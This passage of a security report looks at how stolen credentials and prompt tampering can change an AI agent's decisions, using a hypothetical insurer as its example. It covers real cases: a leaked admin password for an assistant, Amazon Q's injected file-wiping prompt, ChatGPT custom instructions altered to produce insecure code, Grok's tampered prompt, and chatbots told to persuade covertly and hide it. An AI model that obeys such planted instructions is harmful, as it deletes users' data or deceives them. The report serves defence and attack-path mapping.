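Counting claims works for the insurer because its claims are small and similar. A hospital or a bank would also have to consider how much is at stake in each decision, since a credential that affects three large loans a week may matter more than one that affects a thousand card payments.

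### An administrator password on an error page

The insurer's six credentials don't include the administrator password for the web application around the agent, which is easy to leave out of a list that starts with the AI system. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe how much one such password controlled. Their employer, the security consultancy Security Research Labs, published the account in April 2026. After press reports that somebody had hacked an AI agent at the consulting firm McKinsey in two hours, they reviewed an AI assistant that another large organisation had put on the public internet.

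They started with the code that the assistant's web page sends to every visitor's browser. It contained the address of the server behind the assistant, which is common and usually harmless. The server ran on Django, a framework for building websites, and Django's debug mode had been left on. Debug mode helps programmers by displaying a detailed report whenever something fails. A single malformed request, sent without logging in, triggered one of these reports.

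The report contained the assistant's full system prompt and a list of the server's internal addresses. It also contained the user name and password of the main administrator account, because the developers had put them in the server's environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts). The password was weak enough to be on Wikipedia's list of the most common passwords.

The password let them into Django's standard administration page, which had no second login step and no limit on login attempts. From there they could read every conversation and uploaded file, create and delete accounts, and change the login settings. They could also change the assistant's personas, model parameters and behaviour settings. An attacker with the same access could have changed what the assistant told all its users. The attacker could also have created a second administrator account to keep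 access after the first account's password was changed.

The same page displayed OAuth tokens belonging to people who had logged in to the assistant. Microsoft Entra ID, which handled the organisation's logins, had issued the tokens, and the assistant's software kept them in readable form. The tokens were still valid, and one had a scope that allowed reading the profile of every user in the organisation. A sample request returned a complete profile. The directory held millions of accounts, including those of former employees.

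The administrator password ranks above the tokens for influence over decisions because it gave complete control of the assistant. The tokens exposed far more people's data, including millions of profiles, but reading a profile doesn't change any decisions.

This was a demonstration, but on a live system with real users. Rehme and colleagues report using one token to confirm what it opened. They also describe being able to change the assistant's settings, but don't report changing them. The organisation has since fixed the faults. We can't tell from one case how many other assistants have similar faults, and the consultancy sells reviews of this kind.

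They blame haste, saying that managers press for a working assistant and attention goes to the model before the servers around it. In the summary of their Troopers conference talk, *Novel attack techniques targeting the underlying infrastructure of Bedrock applications*, the Varonis researchers similarly argue that their own field, security research, has concentrated almost entirely on attacks such as prompt injection and left the infrastructure largely unexamined.

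### A build token and a coding assistant

The insurer has still not listed a credential for the code of the tools that fetch records and issue payments. Developers write that code, but at many companies an automated build system with its own credentials turns it into a release. In July 2025 an outsider used a build system's credential to put instructions into an Amazon product.

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant for programmers, and one version runs as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub access token with a wider scope than it should have had. An outsider used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code on GitHub, and the build system automatically included it in the next release, version 1.84.0.

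Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the intruder's change to 13 July and its official release by Amazon to 17 July. The added material included a prompt that directed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Programmers could install this release for six days before Amazon discovered the problem on 23 July, after outside researchers raised it. Amazon published a clean version the next day.

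The code did no damage because a syntax error, a mistake in how it was written, kept it from running. AWS found the error when it inspected the code, and concluded that the code had changed nothing in any customer's systems. No safeguard at Amazon prevented the damage. The build system accepted the code and Amazon distributed it, so a more careful intruder could have reached every programmer who installed the release and used the assistant.

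AWS revoked and replaced the token, removed the malicious code from the source and withdrew version 1.84.0, but copies that people had already installed still contained the code. The company asked users to remove those copies, along with any modified versions that other developers had built from that release.

According to BeyondMachines, Amazon appeared to supervise its process for accepting changes from strangers badly, while Amazon's own investigation points to the token. Both explanations could be true, since closer supervision might have caught the change before release however it arrived. BeyondMachines also reports that the intruder wanted to expose what he called Amazon's "AI security theater" and contacted the news site 404 Media himself, which an intruder trying to go unnoticed would have had no reason to do.

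This case is the closest one here to the insurer's problem. In a real attack, an outsider used a credential he had no right to and changed the instructions that an AI product gave its model. The attack failed, so it doesn't show how an assistant would have responded to those instructions, and some models might have refused to delete a user's files.

The insurer should add its build token to the ranking, tied for first with the developer role. A thief with this token can alter the agent's software and replace the tool that fetches customer records. He can also make the software ignore the prompt library and load his own prompt. An investigator could then compare every version in the library and find nothing wrong. The employee who set up the build system may never have thought that its token could affect claims.

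Even for this one product, a list of credentials doesn't cover every attack. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in software that supports the same assistant. An attacker could exploit it without a token by hiding commands in a project's configuration files, which could run when a programmer opened the project and agreed to trust it.

### Write access to model files

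The last part on the list is the model itself. Most thieves would find a prompt easier to change, but some credentials give access to model files, and in 2023 many of these were exposed in public. Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models and datasets, and its users' programs log in with access tokens. In *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado (2023) describes a search that his team at Lasso Security carried out that November. They searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for strings in the tokens' format, then used Hugging Face's service to check which ones worked and what each permitted.

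They found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of the tokens, 655 allowed writing as well as reading, and 77 of those allowed writing to an organisation's account, not only an individual's. The organisations included Meta, which publishes the Llama models, and EleutherAI and BigScience, the groups behind Pythia and Bloom. People had downloaded these organisations' models millions of times. The team could also write to 14 datasets, some with hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

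The researchers proved they had access by creating a new, empty model page called "test" in Meta's Llama account. They report no change to any existing model, so this too was a demonstration. Lanyado does not report any sign that anyone had used the tokens before him, though a thief could have run the same search.

A thief who altered a popular model would not have changed anyone's decisions that day, because the altered version would have affected only people who downloaded it afterward. Companies already running an earlier copy would have kept it. Tampering with a dataset takes even longer to have an effect, because the harm appears only in models later trained on it. Even so, one leaked token could have affected thousands of companies with no connection to the person who leaked it.

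Lanyado reports that Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their tokens on the day he told them. Hugging Face later confirmed in a statement to TechTarget (*Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*) that all the exposed tokens had been revoked.

Several of the conditions behind the 2023 findings have since changed. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running AI applications. SecurityWeek quoted the company as saying that it had removed the tokens that belonged to whole organisations, which made it easier to trace who did what, and had improved its ability to find and cancel leaked tokens. It also planned to retire the older type of token, which simply allowed reading or writing. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reports that the new default would be a fine-grained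 token, which lets a developer choose the permissions and the repositories they apply to.

Hugging Face now also scans the files on its site for leaked secrets, using a tool called TruffleHog. Anyone can report a leaked Hugging Face token, and Hugging Face then cancels it immediately and emails its owner. A researcher who repeated the 2023 search could report each token as he found it instead of tracking down hundreds of owners. These measures don't help much with a token that malware has copied from a developer's computer, because that token may never appear in public.

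The insurer rents its model from a provider, so the credentials that could alter the model belong to the provider's employees. The insurer cannot list those credentials, but it can write the provider's name in that row and ask the provider who can change the model and whether it would tell customers about a change. If the insurer ran a downloaded model instead, it would write the publisher's name and record the exact version of the files it installed.

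## Testing whether people notice that an AI system has been altered

Even if the insurer knows which credentials can change its agent's decisions, it may not know whether anybody would notice a change. Employees read the agent's summaries of 800 claims a day and customers see its answers, so both have a chance to notice. When researchers altered AI systems and watched the people using them, most people noticed nothing, though some of the studies are too small or too loosely controlled to show how often staff would miss an alteration at work.

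### A stolen ChatGPT login

*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has only a victim's ChatGPT login. In the account's settings, he edits the custom instructions, which ChatGPT adds to every request, much like a system prompt for that one account. When the victim later asks for code, ChatGPT writes code with a security flaw. The attacker doesn't alter the model or access the victim's computer, and he can log out before the victim asks for anything.

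The researchers tried 13 classes of flaw from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. They replayed coding requests, many from real ChatGPT conversations, three times with altered instructions and three times without. An attempt succeeded if the code contained the intended flaw and ChatGPT's explanation didn't reveal it. The researchers used a scanning program, CodeQL, to look for the flaws and checked unusual cases by hand.

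| ChatGPT's response | Classes of flaw |
|---|---|
| Wrote the flaw without altered instructions | Unchecked input, unrestricted file uploads, wrong access permissions |
| Sometimes wrote the flaw anyway, and otherwise followed a plain instruction | Failure to check security certificates |
| Followed a plain instruction | Weak or broken encryption, short encryption keys, badly configured login tokens, secrets written to logs |
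| Resisted or warned the user until the researchers used a less direct instruction | Database commands hidden in input, hostile code in web pages, access to forbidden folders, weak password protection, passwords written into code |

The total of 13 overstates what a thief would add, because ChatGPT produced three of the classes with no help from an attacker. The researchers also ran their tests in January 2025 on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced. A newer model might refuse more of these instructions, or it might follow them more closely. According to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's announcements, GPT-6.2 followed 78.1% of especially difficult instructions in OpenAI's tests, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. That improvement helps both the account's owner and anyone else who can edit the instructions.

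Ryu and colleagues then gave two programming tasks to eight people whose ChatGPT accounts carried altered instructions. One task was to save website comments in a database and display the latest five, and the other was to encrypt and decrypt text. Seven of the eight submitted flawed final code for both tasks. The eighth submitted clean code, which the researchers attribute to a shortcoming in their own design. None of the eight reported anything unusual, so the seven-in-eight figure measures how often the flaws got through, not how often people failed to notice the alteration.

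Eight people are too few to estimate the rate precisely. For seven out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 47% to almost 100%. Zero out of eight is compatible with as many as 37% of similar people noticing.

All eight were master's students who rated their programming as intermediate or advanced, and most people in the wider study had formal security training. They were unpaid volunteers, nobody was going to use their code, and the tasks didn't mention security. A developer whose employer will release the code might check it more carefully, and a colleague might review it. The study also had no comparison group using unaltered accounts, so it cannot show how many flaws the same people would have submitted anyway. The replayed requests partly make up for this, since the flaws ChatGPT wrote unprompted did not include database or encryption flaws.

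In a second version of the attack, the victim installs a malicious browser extension, so the attacker needs no stolen login. The extension swaps in flawed code when the victim presses ChatGPT's copy button. In this version, 10 of 13 people submitted flawed code. Of the other three, one had typed the code out by hand, and another thought the computer had pasted a previous participant's work. The results exclude 22 earlier participants, who took part while the researchers were still improving the extension. Four of them noticed something wrong, including one who compared the pasted code with the code on the screen. That comparison would not expose altered custom instructions, because ChatGPT itself then writes the flawed code, so the flaw is also on the screen.

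### Account protections since June 2025

In June 2025, Ryu and colleagues checked how well ChatGPT protected custom instructions. Anyone who could log in to an account could edit them, and logging in usually required the password and access to the owner's email. ChatGPT sent no notification when the instructions were edited, even from another continent, and displayed them only in the settings.

OpenAI has since done more to protect logins than to protect custom instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys, shortens sessions and alerts the owner to each login. A thief with only a password could not enter an account protected this way. Most users must opt in, but OpenAI requires the setting for individuals who use its most capable cybersecurity models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT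 release notes*, users have also had a security history since September 2026. It lists sign-ins and changes to security settings, but the announcement doesn't mention custom instructions.

OpenAI's *Why Am I Being Asked to Verify My Login?* says users may have to pass an extra check when they update "sensitive account information", but doesn't specify whether that includes custom instructions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says edits take effect immediately in all chats, and mentions neither an extra check nor an alert. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a "Sources" list may appear below a reply and may include a custom instruction that shaped it. This is the closest thing to a warning, but OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete, and users have to open it to see the instruction.

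A thief in late 2026 would find some accounts harder to enter, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe any message notifying the owner of an edit. An organisation can check this in a few minutes by changing a harmless line in a test account from a second computer and seeing whether the owner gets a message.

### A change that everyone noticed

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Gizmodo quotes xAI as calling this "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked Grok only for a player's statistics.

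xAI didn't explain who had made the change. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admits that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, and promises new checks on its employees. This points to an insider misusing access rather than an outsider with a stolen credential, though xAI's account proves neither. xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, SpaceDaily reports. It had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025), so anything it did after the first incident failed to prevent the second.

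Grok's users noticed because the change affected so many unrelated conversations. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, offer a definition that makes the point more exact. A poisoned prompt is one for which there is some set of requests, X, such that

f(poisoned prompt, x) ≠ f(original prompt, x) for every request x in X,

where f is the model's answer. They note that a larger X makes for a more powerful attack. It also gives more people a chance to see that something is wrong. X was large enough at Grok to include questions about baseball. The thief who adds a secret phrase to the insurer's prompt affects 24 of the 1,200 claims that the agent decides alone each day, or 2%, and most of the people who see those answers are claimants he has told about the phrase.

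The definition is too loose to use as a test, because a model may word its answer differently on two runs with the same prompt. The insurer would have to compare an agent's decisions across many claims to find out whether a prompt has changed them.

### Larger experiments

The best evidence on altered instructions comes from a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, a random fifth of which had been secretly marked as sponsored. They randomly assigned participants to a search page or one of four versions of a chatbot, with about 400 people in each group. The chatbots ran on five leading models, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

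| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

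A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion also weakened the effect, cutting its advantage over the neutral version from 34.4 percentage points to 13.8. An attacker with stolen credentials faces the same trade-off, and might well accept a smaller effect that lasts for months. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% of people reported some bias. The published scores imply that about 10% did so with the neutral chatbot, which only put sponsored books first, so the 14.6% can't all be assumed to have seen through the concealment.

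Salvi and colleagues also found that the chatbots' success at persuading people correlated more strongly with making the other books less appealing, through added caveats or flat descriptions, than with praising the sponsored ones. The models chose their own methods, so this may not be a causal effect. An altered claims agent could similarly mention the evidence against a claim only briefly, or leave it out.

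The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, as an operator would, but a thief with the insurer's developer role could write to the same place. The bigger difference is that shoppers choosing an e-book had no correct answer to check against. An insurance employee can check the summary against the policy and has a duty to do so, so the shoppers' figures may understate how often trained staff would notice.

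Trained staff did no better than other people in the one large study that compared them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an AI agent, such as picking the best candidate from a pile of CVs. Each person did three of nine jobs, and the researchers had compromised the agent in all of them. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, but in one the researchers poisoned a coding agent's knowledge base so that it recommended a malicious software package. A thief could do something similar with the insurer's connector token.

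Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" answers as noticing. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something. 2.7% of participants could describe the attack correctly. In the job with the poisoned knowledge base, none of the IT professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the other users.

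Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge an agent's work while trusting the process behind it. The explanation is plausible, but the numbers are small. Across all the jobs, 6.8% of the professionals (about 5 of 69) and 9.6% of the others (about 11 of 114) noticed something, so it is safer to conclude that expertise didn't visibly help.

Stronger warnings seemed to help. The share who noticed rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. However, the paper gives two conflicting sets of sizes for these groups. The alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so a company would need a way to recognise suspicious output before it could show such an alert. Nobody in the study used an uncompromised agent, so the study did not measure how often people would have reported a problem when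 there was none.

### A test for the insurer's employees

None of these studies used claims handlers, so the insurer would learn more from its own test. Suppose that 20 employees share the 800 claims that the agent passes on, at 40 claims each. The test team makes two copies of the agent, one with the normal system prompt and one with an extra instruction to leave certain policy exclusions out of its summaries. The team randomly assigns ten employees to each copy and gives everyone the same 40 closed claims, with the customers' names changed. The insurer should refuse four of these claims because of an exclusion that the altered summaries omit.

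The copies must not be able to harm anyone, so they have their own credentials, which give access to nothing else, and they cannot connect to the payment system, live customer records or the real agent's memory. The employees' decisions go into a separate file. Only the test team can read the altered prompt, and the team deletes the copy afterwards. One manager outside the team knows about the test and can stop it, for example if an employee is about to phone a customer.

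The employees should not know that a test is under way, because people who expect a trick will look for one. This involves some deception, which the insurer should handle at least as carefully as a university would. Salvi and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, recruited only people who had agreed to join studies involving deception, and told them the truth at the end. The insurer could tell its staff each January that it will run unannounced tests that year, and promise to keep individual results out of performance reviews. After each test, it should explain what it changed.

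At the end, everyone answers the same neutral question about whether anything seemed unusual. The team also records who reported a problem without prompting, how long it took and where the report went. The results might look like this:

| | Normal copy | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that employees should have refused | 40 | 40 |
| Of those, claims they approved | 4 | 24 |
| Employees who reported a problem | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

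Employees in the normal group wrongly approve 10% of these claims even with honest summaries, so the alteration accounts for 50 percentage points of the 60% error rate. The reports are harder to interpret, because even if the alteration made no difference to reporting, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than half the time. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people in each group to detect a difference of about ten points. The insurer doesn't have 800 claims handlers, but it can repeat the test with different alterations and combine the results. At least one alteration should be as crude as Grok's. If nobody reports even that one, employees may not know whom to tell about problems.

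A low rate of noticing is less alarming for a team than for one person working alone. If each of the 20 employees had the 8.6% chance that Li and colleagues measured, and each noticed independently, the chance that at least one would notice is

1 − 0.914²⁰ ≈ 83%.

The true figure could be much lower, since colleagues who read similar summaries may explain away an oddity in the same way. One employee's suspicion also helps only if someone then compares the prompt and the policy documents with trusted copies. An employee who reports a strange summary and is told that the AI "does that sometimes" probably won't report the next one.

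The test covers only the 800 claims that employees see. For the 1,200 that the agent decides alone, the insurer could send a random sample to employees without the agent's decision or summary, then compare their decisions with the agent's. But a small sample would often miss a change that affects 2% of claims. A daily sample of 50 would include, on average, one of the 24 claims affected by the thief's sentence, and on more than a third of days it would include none.

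## Tracing how a compromise spreads through connected services

The insurer ranked the meeting-notes assistant's refresh token fourth, but only provisionally, because nobody had searched the mail and files it opens. To settle the ranking, someone has to search them for other credentials and find out what those open in turn. This is much easier with a diagram in which each service, account or data store is a point, and each credential is an arrow from the place where a thief could pick it up to the place where it works.

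### Drawing the map

The map has an arrow from one point to another if someone who controls the first can get or use a credential there that the second accepts. A password in a text file gets an arrow from every account that can read the file. If a vault releases a key to only one program, the arrow comes from that program, but not from every account on the same computer.

Each arrow needs a label for what it allows, such as reading, sending requests or making changes. A thief who can only read a mailbox can copy a password from an old message, but he can't use a credential that requires sending mail as the mailbox's owner.

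A credential's reach then follows from a simple procedure. R₀ is the set of points that the stolen credential opens directly, and each round adds whatever the thief can get to next:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {v : a usable arrow runs from some point u in Rₙ to v}.

When a round adds nothing new, the set contains everything the credential can reach. An arrow is usable only if the thief's access at u is enough to follow it.

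Some arrows involve no stolen credential. Because the insurer's agent follows its system prompt, anyone who can change the prompt can direct the agent and, through it, the service role that issues payments. The map therefore needs an arrow to the agent from everything it reads: the prompt, the policy documents, its memory and the output of its tools. An ordinary list of permissions doesn't include these connections.

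The insurer should follow the arrows back from the system prompt to the developer role, then to everyone who can take on that role, and then to where those people keep their passwords and keys. It should also follow the arrows outwards from the agent to find what a thief could do next with the agent's powers or with anything stored beside it. For instance, the live login tokens that Security Research Labs found on an assistant's administration page led to a directory of millions of people.

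### From a notes assistant to 1,200 decisions a day

The insurer's staff search the developer's files and find a two-year-old setup note in which she saved an API key for her user account on the cloud platform where the agent runs. That account can do little by itself, but the platform lets her switch from it to the developer role when she needs to work on the agent, so the map now contains a complete path.

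| From | Credential or connection | To | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers of the assistant's maker | Refresh token and client secret | Developer's mail and files | Reading |
| Developer's files | Saved cloud key | Her cloud user account | A few development tools |
| Her cloud user account | Permission to switch roles | Developer role | Editing and publishing prompts |
| Developer role | Permission to edit and publish prompts | System prompt | Changing the agent's instructions |
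| System prompt | The agent loads it for every claim | 1,200 decisions a day | Influence over all of them |

Nobody at the insurer approved this path. The developer agreed to let a notes tool read her files. An administrator let developers switch roles so that they wouldn't work with full powers all day, which is good practice. Each decision was reasonable given what the person knew, and the saved key linked them. The refresh token belongs near the top of the ranking while it remains valid, because it leads to the developer role.

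The insurer can break the path by cancelling the cloud key. Deleting the note isn't enough, since a thief may already have a copy. The insurer could also require the developer to pass a new login check, which the key alone cannot satisfy, before her account can switch roles.

However, the same folder contains a handover document for the software that updates the policy documents, and whoever wrote it pasted in the connector token. A thief who reads the folder can use that token to add a line to the phone policy. This second path doesn't involve the cloud key, the developer role or the system prompt.

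| What the insurer removes | Path through the prompt | Path through the policy documents |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud key | Broken | Open |
| The account's permission to switch roles | Broken | Open |
| The connector token in the handover document | Open | Broken |
| The assistant's access to the developer's files | Broken for a thief who starts at the assistant's maker | Broken for the same thief |

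Suppose a thief who has reached the files has a 50% chance of finding the cloud key and getting it to work, and a 40% chance with the connector token. If the two chances are independent, he succeeds by at least one path with probability

1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%.

Cancelling the cloud key reduces this to 40%. The percentages are invented, and the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a thief who searches a folder carefully will probably find both. But an insurer that cancelled the key and did nothing else would still have most of its original risk.

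The single change in the last row of the table breaks both paths, but only for a thief who comes in through the assistant. A thief who got the same files through malware on the developer's laptop could still use both. Removing arrows close to the AI system protects against more starting points, but the insurer then has to deal with each way of changing a decision separately. The insurer should probably make both kinds of change, starting by removing the two saved credentials, since nobody needs them where they are.

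A map like this goes out of date quickly. An employee can give one service access to another by clicking "allow" on a consent screen, and the people who maintain the map may never hear of it.

### Context.ai and Vercel

In spring 2026 an attacker followed a path much like the insurer's, from Context.ai, which makes AI agents for office work, into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. Both companies published accounts of the attack. They agree on the route but differ in how certain they are about parts of it.

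Context.ai released an office suite for consumers in June 2025. The suite's agents built documents and presentations, and users could let them act in other applications, such as their Google accounts. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) describes what happened after the attacker obtained that access.

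| Hop | Status |
|---|---|
| An intruder enters Context.ai's computing environment on AWS in March 2026 | Confirmed by Context.ai |
| The intruder takes OAuth tokens belonging to some users of the office suite | "Likely", according to Context.ai |
| The attacker takes over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account | Confirmed by Vercel; Context.ai says the attacker "appears" to have used a stolen token |
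| The attacker enters the employee's Vercel account | Confirmed by Vercel |
| The attacker moves into an internal Vercel environment, then lists and decrypts customers' environment variables | Confirmed by Vercel |
| Someone uses the exposed secrets to enter customers' own systems | A risk that Vercel warns of; it describes no such case |

The intrusion may have begun one step earlier. Trend Micro, a security company, traces it to an infection at Context.ai in about February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, malware that copies passwords and tokens from a computer. Neither company's account mentions this infection.

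The attacker got decrypted variables that Vercel calls "non-sensitive", which means only that customers hadn't marked them as sensitive, a setting that prevents a variable's value from being read back. These variables could still contain secrets, and Vercel advises treating any API keys, database credentials or signing keys among them as exposed. It also says customers must replace such secrets before deleting a project, because a stolen key can keep working elsewhere after the project is deleted. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* describes the incident as a double supply chain attack, since the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach its customers.

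The compromise could have spread much further, because Vercel publishes software packages that other developers build into their own products. An attacker able to alter those packages would have had a path to everyone who installed the next version. Vercel checked with GitHub, Microsoft and two companies that handle or examine such packages, and found no tampering. It closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

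Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so an insurer that mapped connections between companies from contracts and invoices would miss a link like this one. To find such links, the insurer needs the list of outside applications that employees have authorised, which the administrator of a company's Google or Microsoft accounts can usually look up. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other administrators could search for it, and warned that the wider theft might affect hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations.

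Vercel traces the incident to a compromised outside tool, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. These are two steps in the same attack path, and removing either would have stopped this attacker.

Companies that rely on suppliers for warnings may get them late. Context.ai detected the intrusion in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, told one customer and shut down the affected environment. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens too. Shutting down the environment could not recover any tokens already copied from it. If the maker of the insurer's notes assistant suffered a similar break-in, the insurer might first discover it in its own logs.

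Neither company reports that the attacker changed any AI system's decisions. The case is good evidence that a token granted to an AI tool can let an attacker move through several organisations. It includes nothing like the last two steps of the insurer's path, from the developer role to the prompt and from the prompt to the claims.

### Salesloft Drift

An attacker can also go directly from one supplier to hundreds of customers. Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, which puts a chat agent on companies' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025, attackers used stolen copies of these tokens.

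Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers copied data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The team knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 9 August the attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

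A map of the connections would show Drift linked to every customer, but each customer could see only its own link, which would have looked like an ordinary connection between two business products. Google found that the attackers also searched the records they had copied for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Any of these could have given them a way into other systems.

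Keys for large cloud services often begin with recognisable characters, so a program can find them in millions of records without anyone reading the text. Such a search could turn up the cloud key in the insurer's setup note even if the thief had never heard of the insurer. The thief would still have to discover that the key led to a claims agent.

### The Binance theft, from June to October 2026

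In the largest recent case, attackers took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, after five months of preparation. The main account is an initial report by Binance (2026), published five days later, while the company was still investigating. Binance withheld some technical details so that other attackers could not use them.

In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet systems team, whom the company calls Engineer A, used a search engine to look for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers. Binance's security staff noticed the infection, replaced his computer and changed all the related credentials. By then the attackers had learned his job and which colleagues worked on the wallets.

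In September they approached someone else, Engineer B, whose profile on a job-hunting site mentioned Binance. A supposed project director contacted him there. A supposed recruiter then interviewed him by live video and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos, apparently to win his trust. Engineer B had a second interview with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist.

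Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports Binance's account of the rest of what happened. Near the end of the second interview, the interviewer told Engineer B to download an assignment to his work computer. The assignment ran hostile code during setup, replaced part of a genuine development tool and connected the computer to a server that the attackers controlled. Binance's security software didn't detect it. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, adds that the attackers removed traces of how they had got in.

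On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer to access an internal AI tool, which they then used to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a third employee, Engineer C, who wrote wallet software. Engineer A's computer held a token that let anyone holding it deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Binance had changed his credentials in June, so it either issued this token later or missed it during the clean-up. Either way, the attackers already knew that his computer was worth attacking again.

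On 29 October the attackers logged in to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script. This gave them access to the wallet signing service. A blockchain accepts a transfer only with a valid cryptographic signature, and this service produced signatures for Binance's hot wallets, the ones connected to the internet. The attackers could order transfers without going through the normal withdrawal process.

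Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, they moved 233.46 million XRP out of five wallets, along with about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP. Greig values these first transfers at almost $400 million. An internal alert went off and Binance began to investigate, but the attackers then moved out 18,270 bitcoins, worth about $1.4 billion. On these figures, later transfers account for about $4.5 billion, or roughly 70% of the total.

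Those later transfers were hard to stop because the attackers had changed a wallet's permissions. Ethereum's EIP-7702 mechanism lets an account delegate some of its powers to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The attackers got the signing service to approve 50 transactions that delegated such powers to their own contract, which could then move assets without the signing service.

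Binance suspended withdrawals, but shutting down its own wallet services had no effect on the delegations, which were on the blockchain. It also had no single private key to cancel them quickly, because the wallet split signing between several parties. Staff had to develop a special procedure during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ETH, went through at 23:56 UTC, and Binance cleared the delegation at 00:10.

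The delegation remained after the access used to create it had ended, as did the thief's sentence in the insurer's prompt. A map for stopping an ongoing theft should therefore include what the thief may have written as well as the accounts he has entered.

Binance said it would cover the loss itself, and that it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) holds North Korea responsible, which North Korea denies.

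Binance's *Security Incident Update*, the first public explanation, came out a few hours after the theft and suggested that a compromised engineer's laptop had given an attacker access to a service container. This was a sensible early finding, but it covered only the last part of the route. If the investigation had ended there, Binance could have replaced the laptop and cancelled its token while the attackers still controlled Engineer B's computer and the AI tool.

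### What the internal AI tool did on 20 October

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens with the claim that the hackers used an internal AI tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but its timeline supports a narrower claim. On 20 October, the attackers used the tool and Engineer B's computer to gain control of systems that two wallet developers used. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the signing service.

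The published accounts therefore place the AI tool in the middle of the attack, where it helped the attackers reach more computers. They don't describe an AI deciding to release funds or approving a withdrawal after someone altered its instructions. The signing service produced signatures it should have refused, but nothing in these accounts suggests that a language model caused this.

It is less clear how the tool helped. It may have had permission to run commands on colleagues' computers, stored their credentials, or passed a file or link to people who trusted it. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the controls allowed too much but doesn't show which explanation is right. On a map of these connections, the tool would be a point with arrows to at least two engineers' machines, and Engineer B's computer could already use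 the tool.

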